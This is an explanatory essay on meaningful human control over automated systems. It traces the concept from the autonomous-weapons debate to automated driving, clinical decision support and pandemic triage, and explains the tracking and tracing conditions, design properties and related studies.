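# Meaningful human control in automated driving, healthcare and pandemic triage

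## How an idea from the weapons debate reached cars, clinics and triage

Meaningful human control is enough control over an automated system for people to steer it by their reasons and be responsible for what it does. Campaigners introduced the phrase in 2013 in the debate on autonomous weapons. Philosophers, engineers and psychologists have since applied it to civilian systems, including automated cars, artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, and software that helps decide which patients get scarce hospital beds in a pandemic.

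In automated driving, the typical case is a driver supervising a car that steers itself. In 2016 one such driver died because the car's software mistook a large white truck ahead for sky. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the first full philosophical account of the idea, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) mention the crash alongside an imagined drone that kills civilians by mistake. They ask how anyone can still be responsible in either case when a system acts with so little human control.

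In a hospital, software might show a doctor a score indicating that a patient has a high risk of getting worse overnight. The decision is hers, and she can disregard the score. But she may have no idea how the software produced it, other patients are waiting, and she will have to explain the outcome whatever she decides.

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes hypothetical software that sorts patients as they arrive at a hospital during a pandemic. Two patients need intensive care, but only one bed is free. The software could advise a doctor, pass both patients to the doctor, or make the decision itself using priorities the doctor set earlier. The paper lists autonomous driving, healthcare and pandemic triage as "morally salient" domains, meaning areas where decisions have to respect moral values as well as technical goals.

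### The weapons debate

In a 2011 doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that turning a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor into one that fires based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this could be legal, provided the system properly assessed the laws of war. But in March 2013 a defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control.

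Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a briefing paper by a British non-governmental organisation that works on harm from weapons, appeared the next month and set the two statements against each other. The minister's promise ruled out very little. Somebody sets the parameters of every mission, even for a weapon that then finds and attacks its targets alone, and Article 36 held that this is clearly not sufficient. The organisation called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three requirements:

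- The operator and the planners have adequate information about the target area, the reason the system suggested a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon.
- A human operator starts the attack by a positive action.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for what follows.

Some weapons already strained these requirements. Ship-mounted anti-missile systems fire automatically at whatever matches certain indicators. The usual defence is that the operator understands the sensor and limits where and for how long the system runs. Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how wide those limits could be. Three years later, Article 36 (2016) stated a general rule that, in equally complex environments, a machine is under less human control if it operates alone over a larger area or for a longer time. This is because people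 may walk into the area, or the commander's intentions may change after the launch. Control in this sense is a matter of degree, which makes it harder to set a threshold.

Article 36 reasoned from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, with no real awareness of what is happening, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it has to be substantive. The word "meaningful" marks that threshold without specifying where it lies. When critics called the word vague, Article 36 replied that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open, and that the phrase was there to structure a discussion. That is a fair answer in diplomacy, but it gives little guidance to an engineer who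 has to build a system.

The phrase travelled quickly. In November 2013 Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) brought it to states meeting in Geneva under the UN's weapons convention. In 2015 an open letter signed by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and about a thousand AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". (Calvert, Johnsen and George, in *Automated Vehicles*, date the concept to that letter, two years too late.)

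*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, points out that people dropped the words "over individual attacks" after "meaningful human control", so the control might now apply to a whole weapon system, to its critical functions or to each attack. Civilian users of the phrase had a harder problem, because nothing in a car journey or a course of treatment corresponds neatly to an attack. They had to decide afresh what the control should apply to.

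### Why a person in the loop was not enough

The campaign grew out of a worry about responsibility gaps that is older than the phrase "meaningful human control". A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explained how this happens. Normally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. The manual transfers control to the operator by describing what the machine will do. But if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can still predict its behaviour, so it seems unjust to blame either of them.

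One of Matthias's examples is a system that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Its programmers have made sure that it hardly ever misses a cancer, but this produces more false alarms, so some healthy people will be told they have cancer. The programmers made a sensible trade-off and everyone knew the machine's limits, so it is unclear who is responsible for a false diagnosis. In a footnote, Matthias rejects the solution of having an expert check each result and take responsibility for it, because the system was meant for places without a pathologist and nobody would need it if every machine could have its own expert.

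That reply works for a remote rural clinic, but not for a hospital where software advises a doctor who is already present, or for a car with a licensed driver at the wheel. Those settings can have a human in the loop, a person who must approve or can stop the machine's decision, but having that person in place does not necessarily close the gap.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give three reasons why it may not:

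- A person may be able to influence some parts of a process while having no influence on the parts that matter most morally, or may lack the information and options to do anything useful. They borrow the example of someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on.
- A person whose deliberate actions do make a real difference may still be unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do.
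- Some forms of legal liability need only a simple causal link, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Naming somebody as responsible who lacks these is unfair, and courts may find it hard to enforce.

The second reason fits the driver in the 2016 crash rather well. A person can have the steering wheel within reach and not know that the software might mistake a truck for the sky. The two authors' own proposal has two conditions. A system's behaviour should respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people (tracking), and its actions should be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that they are responsible for it (tracing).

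### The move to roads and hospitals

Their paper ended with self-driving cars, which Delft University of Technology had already begun to work on. From 2017 to 2021, a team of engineers, philosophers and psychologists there ran a project on meaningful human control over automated driving, funded by the Dutch research council NWO. *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, a notice from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, lists Toyota, DAF Trucks and the Dutch infrastructure ministry among the participants. TU Delft's *New research project Meaningful Human Control* announced three test cases: cars that a person can drive or leave to the automation, small driverless "pods", and platoons of trucks.

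At the time, public discussion of the ethics of automated cars focused on imaginary emergencies in which a car must hit one person or another. The Delft team asked the more ordinary question of what control and responsibility drivers, designers and regulators should each keep. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) argue that somebody has to work this out because automation redistributes the demands on people among these groups, and sometimes adds new ones, rather than removing them.

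How much the driver keeps depends on the level of automation. The standard scale, which dates from 2014, comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body:

- **Level 0:** the person drives. The car may give warnings or intervene for a moment, which SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) does not count as driving automation.
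- **Level 1:** the car helps with either steering or speed.
- **Level 2, partial automation:** the car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver must watch the road at all times and stays responsible.
- **Level 3:** the car drives itself under some conditions, and the person must take over on request.
- **Level 4:** the car drives itself within a limited area and needs no human driver there.
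- **Level 5:** the car drives itself on all roads and in all conditions.

*Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor." According to a handout by PAVE (2026), an education campaign on automated vehicles, the person in the seat is driving at every level up to Level 2, "even if your feet are off the pedals". From Level 3 upwards, that person is not driving while the feature is on, though at Level 3 they have to be ready to resume driving.

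The idea has been discussed in less depth in medicine. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, searched the literature up to September 2021 and found 42 health-related records that used the term. The earliest was from 2016, and more than 80% were from 2019 or later. Of the 42, 28 gave the concept no more than a paragraph or two, and many described it as important without explaining what they meant by it. The records covered uses of AI ranging from surgical robots to pandemic monitoring. A central use is clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information, a risk score or a recommendation about a patient.

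The triage work at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, grew out of earlier research on dividing moral decisions between people and machines. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) set out several ways to do this, using surgical robots and surveillance drones as examples. The pandemic made triage a more pressing example. The 2021 paper tested three such divisions with health professionals in a simulated emergency unit, and Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) report a further experiment, run in February 2021 with people from outside medicine.

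Triage means sorting patients to decide who gets which care, and how soon. Normally, a doctor considers only the interests of the patient in front of them. In a crisis, when there is not enough care for everyone, the aim shifts to the good of the whole group. The Dutch call this situation "code black". During the second wave of COVID-19, the Dutch government prepared a code black protocol that included non-medical considerations. The protocol set off a heated public debate, but hospitals never had to use it.

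### How the three domains differ

Triage is part of healthcare, and the review by Hille and colleagues draws on the 2021 TNO paper, but scarcity changes the decision enough to treat triage separately. All three domains differ from the weapons case in which the idea took shape. A campaigner against autonomous weapons can always ask that an attack not be launched if no human can judge it. Medicine has no such safe default because, as Hille and colleagues note, failing to act often has severe consequences for the patient. A car at speed on a motorway cannot simply do nothing either.

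The plainest difference is how much time people have to decide. The driver of a Level 2 car may have a second or two. A doctor reading a risk score usually has minutes and sometimes days, although van der Waa and colleagues observe that surgery involves both urgent and less urgent decisions, since bleeding needs a decision at once and disinfecting a wound can wait. In triage each decision may take only minutes, but waiting for one also harms patients. Patients in the TNO simulation received no care until somebody had triaged them, and they got worse in the meantime.

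People can exercise control in advance, so short reaction times do not rule it out altogether. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a NATO research group whose definition covers everything from an intervention within seconds to choices engineers make months earlier, when they design the system. In an example from Calvert and colleagues, a carmaker can restrict automation to daylight if the car's sensors work poorly in low light. A hospital similarly exercises control in advance when it writes its triage rules before a crisis. However, people who decide in advance cannot see the particular patient or road.

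The risk also falls on different people in each setting. A driver shares it with passengers and with people outside the car, who had no say in how the car drives. In medicine, a bad score physically endangers the patient rather than the doctor, but the patient can at least take part in the decision. Hille and colleagues list the weight of individual preferences among the main differences between medicine and weapons. Triage largely removes this safeguard, because when two patients want the same bed, asking them what they prefer does not settle who should have it.

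Professional rules are firmest in ordinary medicine, which has long-negotiated moral and legal principles and demands a high level of evidence. Driving also has a clear rule. According to Calvert and colleagues, the driver of a present-day automated car is always responsible and must intervene immediately if necessary, but they doubt it is reasonable to expect this of someone who has become more of a passenger. Drivers are mostly not professionals, and ordinary driving lessons do not prepare them to supervise a machine.

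Crisis triage has written guidelines, but they are new, disputed and incomplete. Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of guidelines that favour younger patients and fitter patients. These two rules conflict when a doctor must choose between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one, so following them does not settle whom to admit.

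## The two conditions: tracking human reasons and tracing actions to a person

A test of whether anyone controls a self-steering car, a risk score or a triage rule has to fit all three. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took theirs from the philosophy of free will, where philosophers have long disputed how much control a person needs over an ordinary act to be responsible for it.

### From one mind to a system of people and machines

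They start from compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes in their brains, upbringing and circumstances. Some opponents think responsibility depends on a human power to escape such causes. Machines lack that power, so on this view responsibility might be lost as soon as a person delegates part of a decision to a machine. Compatibilists can instead ask what people may delegate, and on what terms.

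The particular theory comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that people are responsible for the actions over which they have "guidance control". This depends on the mechanism behind the action, meaning the process that led the person to act. It has two requirements:

- **The mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons.** Given strong reasons to act differently, the person would recognise them and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances.
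- **The mechanism is the person's own.** She sees, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects.

Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an injured stranger in the street and recognise that he has a reason to help and could do so safely, yet be unable to leave the house. A brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because she knew the method was random when she chose it.

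Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerned a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it with a claim from cognitive science, that human decision-making can include tools and surroundings as well as the brain. The mechanism behind a car journey might then include the driver, the steering software, the dashboard and the engineers. I think readers who doubt that minds extend into dashboards can still accept this extension, because it requires only that people act through the systems they build and use. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition. Both are necessary for meaningful human control.

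### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it is "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", no matter how many devices and layers of software separate the person from the effect. People must also be able to demonstrate and verify that the system is responsive in this way.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer leaves a Wimbledon final to make coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match against Nadal, and switches off, sure that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win this year's match, so the viewer's belief is true, and it is also reasonable. However, the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost, so on Nozick's theory he does not know who won.

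Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this kind of "what if" test twice:

- If the facts were different in a morally relevant way, the system would register the difference.
- If the relevant people's reasons were different, the system's behaviour would change accordingly.

A good record is not enough to show that a system tracks human reasons. In one example, an image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly, but it was responding to the snow in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A hospital risk score could go wrong in the same way if it had learned which wards send in the sickest patients instead of how ill each patient is. It would do well in tests until the hospital reorganised its wards.

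Systems that work with probabilities can still meet the tracking condition. Somebody has to set a threshold for how reliably the system must respond to human reasons, and the threshold may differ between settings. For instance, a care robot should respond more readily to a user's distress than a robot in a shop.

The tracking condition requires human reasons, but they need not be the operator's. A car should follow traffic law and sometimes the unwritten customs of the road, even if its driver interprets the rules differently. Later work ranks these reasons by their distance from the act. The reasons also need not be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that if a commander intends an unlawful attack and knowingly carries it out with a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon is under control and the commander is culpable.

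Engineers can also improve tracking without changing the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if the road authority gives automated cars a separate lane.

### Tracing

Drunk driving is the standard example of tracing. When he crashes, the driver may be too drunk to meet the conditions for responsibility. He is still responsible, because he chose to drink earlier, knowing that he would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

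With automated systems, the trail can run through many people and machines. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system:

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

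Being "in a position to understand" a system is a weaker requirement than actually understanding it. Elsewhere in the paper, though, the two philosophers want tracing to provide not only someone to blame after harm occurs, but also people who are able and motivated to prevent it. Someone who merely could have understood the system may not meet that requirement.

Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. A hospital might have software that responds well to everything its clinicians care about and changes when they revise their priorities. Its developers might know exactly where it fails but assume that the doctors will answer for its use, while the doctors accept this responsibility but overestimate the software. The software would then meet the tracking condition but not the tracing condition, because nobody meets both requirements. Santoni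 de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between a weapon's programmers and the commanders who deploy it.

Tracing can also succeed when tracking fails. Suppose an engineer knows that her company's cruise control does not respond to temporary speed limits at roadworks, but she approves its release and accepts that she will have to answer for it. Her decision makes tracing easy, but the road authority's reason for slowing traffic has no effect on the car, so tracking fails. This assumes that the authority's reasons count. If only the engineer's reasons counted, the car would satisfy the tracking condition, just as the commander's unlawful weapon does.

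### Control without approving every act

Neither condition requires a person to approve each thing the system does. Some critics of autonomous weapons argued that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start every attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda replied that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance in time and space, but doubt that existing procedures ensure it. A general would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, the risk that the enemy will hack it, and the training of its operators, among other things. The general may not be capable of assessing all this, even when ordered to.

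Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, gives a more concrete example of control in advance. An anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations can tell a tank from a car, but perhaps not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or deploy it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. Wood calls the demand for live control over each attack a "ban in disguise", since it would also rule out anti-missile systems that militaries have used for decades.

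In civil aviation, a less contentious case, pilots normally defer to an automatic avoidance system when two aircraft are about to collide, because there is no time to do anything else. Their control lies largely in what happened beforehand. Pilots should check, or have others check, that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. They rely on designers, inspectors and mechanics for this, and if those people failed them, responsibility may trace back to those people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to build systems that users can examine in this way.

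The pilot is in control despite being briefly out of the loop, whereas a person who presses a button by reflex is in the loop but not in control. Causal influence is not enough for control either. A person acting under a potent drug causes his actions, but they no longer respond to his reasons.

The feeling of control is a separate matter. After a month without trouble, a driver may feel entirely in control of a car whose weaknesses she has never learned. Still, the feeling has some bearing on tracing. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a review of earlier research, that people's sense of causing an action tends to fall as automation increases, and that people who feel they did not cause something are less likely to accept responsibility for it.

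Legally naming someone as a supervisor does not give them control. Legal duties still matter on this account, because a person's recognised role helps determine what others can fairly hold them responsible for.

### Four properties that designers can work on

An engineer cannot carry out the instruction to "track the relevant reasons". Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) therefore translated the conditions into four properties of a system in *Meaningful human control*. The thirteen authors, including van den Hoven, came from engineering, computer science, philosophy and design.

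One of their examples is a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. The driver need not keep her hands on the wheel, but she has to stay alert and take over when the car gives a visual alert and a loud sound. The car does not monitor whether she is paying attention. The manufacturer emphasises in its advertising how much the car can do alone.

Carmakers already define an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and traffic conditions that the automation can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral boundary to create a moral operational design domain, because a system ought not to do everything it can do, just as a hammer can injure someone but should not be used that way. For the car, the designers would have to write down the reasons at stake, such as avoiding crashes, saving time and giving older people more independence, and work out what to do when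 these conflict. They would then have to keep the car within the boundary. Digital maps can confine it to certain roads, but moral limits are less clear, so people must remain able to judge when to depart from them. People must also be free to decide that the system should not operate in some settings at all.

**Compatible representations.** The driver needs a correct picture of what the car can do, and the software needs a workable model of her and of other people on the road. The dangerous mismatch occurs when the driver relies on the automation while the software is set to rely on her, so nobody is steering. Designers also have to decide how detailed the car's model should be, for example whether it includes only a pedestrian's position and path or also an estimate of the pedestrian's age and intentions. The advertising in this example undermines this property because it encourages drivers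 to expect too much of the car.

**Ability and authority to control the system.** Here the group borrowed a rule from research on human-machine systems, which one can write as

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. The driver has the authority to brake, steer or take over at any time, but she cannot use it if the alert comes at the last second, she has lost track of the traffic, or her skills have faded from lack of practice. The arrangement is at fault because it gives her more responsibility than she can meet. Designers could have the car draw her attention back earlier, switch to a safe fallback, or share the steering with her continuously.

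**Links to people who are aware of their responsibility.** A forward link means that whoever makes a morally significant decision about the car knows at the time that they are responsible for it. A backward link means that after any outcome, investigators can readily find the decisions that led to it. Both require the company to record its design choices and the reasons for them. For example, a car might detect an accident, pull over, and remind the driver of her duty to help the victims. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that explicit links may demand more than the original tracing condition did, but they want such links because otherwise nobody could check whether tracing holds, especially when many people and technologies contributed to the result.

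The car does poorly by this standard, even though it has a steering wheel and a licensed driver who can overrule it. Checking for a human in the loop would not reveal most of what it lacks.

### Other ways to define the term

The triage researchers cite a NATO research group's definition, under which people have control if they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system, either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they do not. The group's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, published in December 2025, also distinguishes control by one person from control spread over several, and direct from indirect control. The group's view is close to the Delft view because, according to the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector, it treats control as part of a complex system of people and technology rather than as a simple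 attribute.

The NATO definition is easier to test, since an experimenter can find out what people knew and how long they had. But it covers only the opportunities a system gives people, whereas tracking also covers how the whole system behaves. Suppose a doctor has an hour to study a triage list and may reject it. She has an informed choice in sufficient time, even if the software that produced the list ignores the hospital's guidelines. A defender of the definition could answer that a properly informed doctor would reject such a list, which is probably true when she isn't busy. If she approves it, though, the system meets the NATO definition but fails the tracking condition. The NATO definition also does not require her to know that she is responsible.

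Other philosophers analyse the parts of the phrase "meaningful human control" instead of settling on one definition. The human might be the designer, the operator, the government or the person affected. A cyclist who catches a driver's eye at a junction knows that the driver has seen her. With an automated car she loses some control over her own safety, however well the engineers control the car. The things people control vary too, from the data used to train a system to the places where anyone may use it. This analysis also reveals an oddity in the tracking condition, since a machine with good enough moral reasoning could, in principle, respond to human reasons with no person taking part in the decision. It is doubtful that this counts as human control, and on the Delft account tracing is the condition that requires a person to be involved.

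It also matters why people want control. They may want fewer mistakes, someone to hold responsible, respect for the dignity of those affected, consent from those people, or public trust in an institution. These aims can conflict. With one intensive care bed and two patients, a hospital that cares only about accuracy should give the doctor whatever role makes the combined error rate lowest, which might be no role at all. If dignity requires that a human make such a decision, the doctor should have the last word even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate. Consent requires an explanation that patients or the public can challenge, while trust might require only the appearance of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their account around responsibility, so we shouldn't expect it to achieve all the other aims.

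### Are the conditions too vague to fail?

The two conditions were supposed to give designers something firmer than the "space for discussion and negotiation" that Roff and Moyes saw in the campaigners' phrase. But they rely on "relevant" reasons, "relevant" people and "sufficient" responsiveness, so somebody who wants a system to pass could pick the reasons it happens to follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede part of this, acknowledging that two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which norms it should follow.

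Wood makes the opposite objection, that the tracking condition rules out control over things we plainly do control. He sets his office thermostat to 72°F, but a colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition and could fall ill if the room is too cold. That is a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat cannot respond to it. Even a smart thermostat that learned to adjust the room to Wood's comfort might lower the temperature because he was wearing a thick sweater. In Wood's view, he still controls the thermostat and has merely forgotten his colleague. Similarly, a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun and uses it with gross negligence.

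The thermostat example weakens the tracking condition less than it seems to, because the condition applies to people and machines together. Wood would have changed the setting if he had thought of his colleague, so the combined system can respond to the reason, and the failure is his. This reply is weaker in a variation he adds, where he can change the setting only early in the morning, because even the combined system cannot respond for the rest of the day. Anyone assessing control therefore has to specify who and what belongs to the system, and over what period, for the verdict to mean much.

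Some systems still clearly fail. The wolf classifier fails tracking, and the hospital software whose developers and doctors each leave a gap fails tracing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make a similar point about their four properties, each of which is a matter of degree. Having all four does not guarantee meaningful human control, but a system that completely lacks one of them does not have it. They leave how much is enough to be settled by close study of each setting. This gives designers a minimum and a direction for improvement, but it doesn't tell them when a system has enough control, so borderline cases will stay disputed.

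The properties can also be measured, at least in part. George and colleagues put 24 drivers, mostly students and researchers at Delft, in a simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car kept to 50 km/h while they overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In each automated trial, the software failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene. In half of these trials, the driver and the automation both exerted force on the steering wheel throughout. In the other half, the automation yielded whenever the driver steered firmly enough and resumed after the driver let go.

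After each trial, the drivers used a scale from 1 to 10 to rate statements drawn from the properties, such as whether they had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. The more their steering conflicted with the automation's, the less they felt that the car understood them. Drivers complained when the wheel resisted them and liked gentle guidance that matched what they were trying to do.

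The group was small and fairly uniform, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method. The ratings show how drivers perceived their control, so the team compared them with what happened during the drives. The questionnaire covered representations, control and responsibility, but had no item for the moral operational design domain, where designers have to decide whose reasons the car should follow.

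## Tracking in driving: whose reasons the car should follow

In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' comparison, a system should track people's reasons as the mercury in a thermometer tracks room temperature. But a car on a public road must respond to its driver, other road users, its manufacturer and the legislature, and their reasons often conflict.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, tried to make the tracking condition usable for designers of dual-mode cars, which switch between human and automatic driving. They treat tracking as a matter of degree, so a designer can use it to compare two versions of the same car.

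### From levels of driving to a scale of reasons

Traffic psychologists already had a way to describe a driver's control. In 1985, John Michon divided driving into three levels:

- **Strategic:** planning the trip, such as choosing a destination and a route.
- **Tactical:** carrying out manoeuvres, such as overtaking, merging or giving way.
- **Operational:** steering, braking and accelerating from moment to moment.

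In Michon's model, higher levels constrain lower ones. A driver who has chosen the motorway has to merge, and to merge she has to accelerate and steer. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio take the model to imply that someone controls a car to the extent that it responds to their plans, manoeuvres or operations. On this view, partial automation takes over the lower levels and leaves the driver with the top one.

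They think this requires too little for control. A person who only enters a destination would count as being in control, even if she had no idea how the car would get there. The steering software would also count as a controller, although nobody can hold software responsible for a crash. Michon's levels also describe only the driver's reasoning, leaving out everyone else with a stake in how the car behaves.

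To include those people, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turned to the philosophy of action. Elizabeth Anscombe had observed in the 1950s that people explain acts by intentions that may be close to the act or further from it. Michael Bratman later distinguished intentions to act now from intentions to act in the future, which usually belong to larger plans. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are also reasons for action, because they coordinate behaviour much as plans do.

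Reasons can be placed on a scale from proximal to distal. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, leave the motorway to get home, and want to be home early so that she is rested for work. All of these reasons explain the same turn of the wheel, but each is more distal than the one before. Traffic laws and social values are more distal still. Distal reasons tend to be more complex and to form earlier, and they affect the car only through more proximal ones.

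Only the order of reasons on the scale matters. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars around a crater may wait about 14 minutes for it to respond, but the wish to steer away is still the most proximal reason for the manoeuvre. The scale also helps identify the people involved, because proximal reasons typically belong to drivers and the most distal ones to governments and societies. It does not rank reasons by importance, so designers still have to decide which should take priority.

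### Why obeying the steering wheel is not enough

A dual-mode car tracks its driver's proximal reasons well. It slows when she brakes and gives her back direct control when she touches the wheel or pedals. By this measure, even the driver in the 2016 Tesla crash was in control of his car, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that two of the driver's reasons conflicted. He meant to leave the steering and braking to the car, as his long inactivity showed, but he also meant to arrive safely. The car responded only to the first. Its sensors missed the lorry, and although it had warned him several times, it had no way to act on his lack of supervision. A car that tracked his more distal reason, to arrive safely, might have slowed gradually and stopped in the emergency lane once he ignored the warnings.

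They therefore hold that more automation can produce more meaningful human control. Obeying a brake pedal takes little technology, whereas responding reliably to somebody's plan to get home safely takes better sensors and software than the Tesla had. The distinction has since spread beyond cars. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper on AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, notes that "proximal tracking can be impeccable while distal tracking fails".

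However, a car that follows a driver's distal reasons will sometimes override what she is doing now. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate one way to handle this with two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if, and only if, it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

In the first story, Lucy distrusts automation and drives herself home in thick fog. The car leaves her in control until it detects a wreck in her lane and swerves around it. Her intention to drive straight on conflicted with her plan to get home safely, so the car followed the plan.

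John reaches the same wreck with the automation on. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and tries to accelerate away. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help. His legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

Lucy's car served her purposes, but John's frustrated both his immediate wish and his plan. If his car is under meaningful human control, that control belongs largely to the society that made the law. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not necessarily campaigning for cars like this and that other rules could give drivers more freedom, but they leave open which priorities to choose.

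They also respond to the engineering objection that a car doesn't understand enough to recognise reasons and conflicts. They argue that a supervisor or the design of the road can supply some of that understanding.

### A cyclist and a solid line

A more ordinary case is harder for the two rules. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, describe a passenger whose automated car is taking her to an important meeting. If the car keeps its speed, she will arrive on time, in 20 minutes. The car then comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty, and there is no safe passing zone in sight.

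The first step is to list whose reasons are at stake and what each implies:

| Person | Reasons | What they imply |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or passenger | To pass now; more distally, to arrive on time and unharmed | Overtake if the road is clear |
| Cyclist | To ride safely, without a car close beside or behind | Pass with plenty of room, or drop well back |
| Designer | To build a car that stays safe when sensors fail or the driver's attention lapses | Overtake only if the car can reliably confirm that the lane is clear |
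| Lawmaker | To prevent crashes by keeping vehicles in their lanes | Stay behind the line |

The second step is to compare the options, none of which satisfies everyone. If the car stays behind the cyclist, the passenger is late for her meeting. If it squeezes past within its own lane, it frightens or endangers the cyclist. If it crosses the line, it gives the cyclist room and gets the passenger to her meeting on time, but breaks the law.

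The third step is to apply Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules, though the scale alone does not settle whether the car should cross the line. The law is more distal than the passenger's plan, so the car should wait. But the lawmaker wanted the line to prevent crashes, and passing safely in an empty lane arguably does not defeat that purpose. If the purpose counts as more distal than the law itself, the same rules might let the car cross. However, the road authority may have painted the line because of a dip or a driveway that the car's sensors cannot see, which is a good reason to obey it even when the lane looks empty.

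Engineers can also put numbers on the reasons. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, score how well the car's behaviour satisfies the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver, from 0 to 1. If any score falls below a set threshold, the car plans a new path. The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays on its own side. Once the car is a distance d over the line, the score becomes

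R = e^(−0.2d).

The driver's score stays at 1 until the car has followed the cyclist closely for longer than the driver will tolerate. It then falls as e^(−0.2t), where t is the time since that limit was passed. The cyclist's score combines how close the car is with how long it has stayed there.

Suppose distances are in metres, times are in seconds and every threshold is 0.5. Five seconds past the driver's limit, her score is about 0.37, so the car looks for another path. Moving one metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score only to about 0.82, so the car may overtake. These settings treat one metre over the line as being as bad as one extra second of waiting. The reasons themselves don't determine this equivalence, and the team says designers can adjust the constants. The designer has no score, but whoever chooses the constants and thresholds largely decides what the car does.

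### What experts said about the cyclist

Suryana and colleagues interviewed specialists in automated driving to find out which reasons a car should respond to. They contacted 35 and interviewed 18, twelve from universities and six from industry, whose fields included motion planning, ethics, law and psychology. The interviewees first answered open questions about what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They then watched a video of the cyclist case, predicted what would happen next and explained why.

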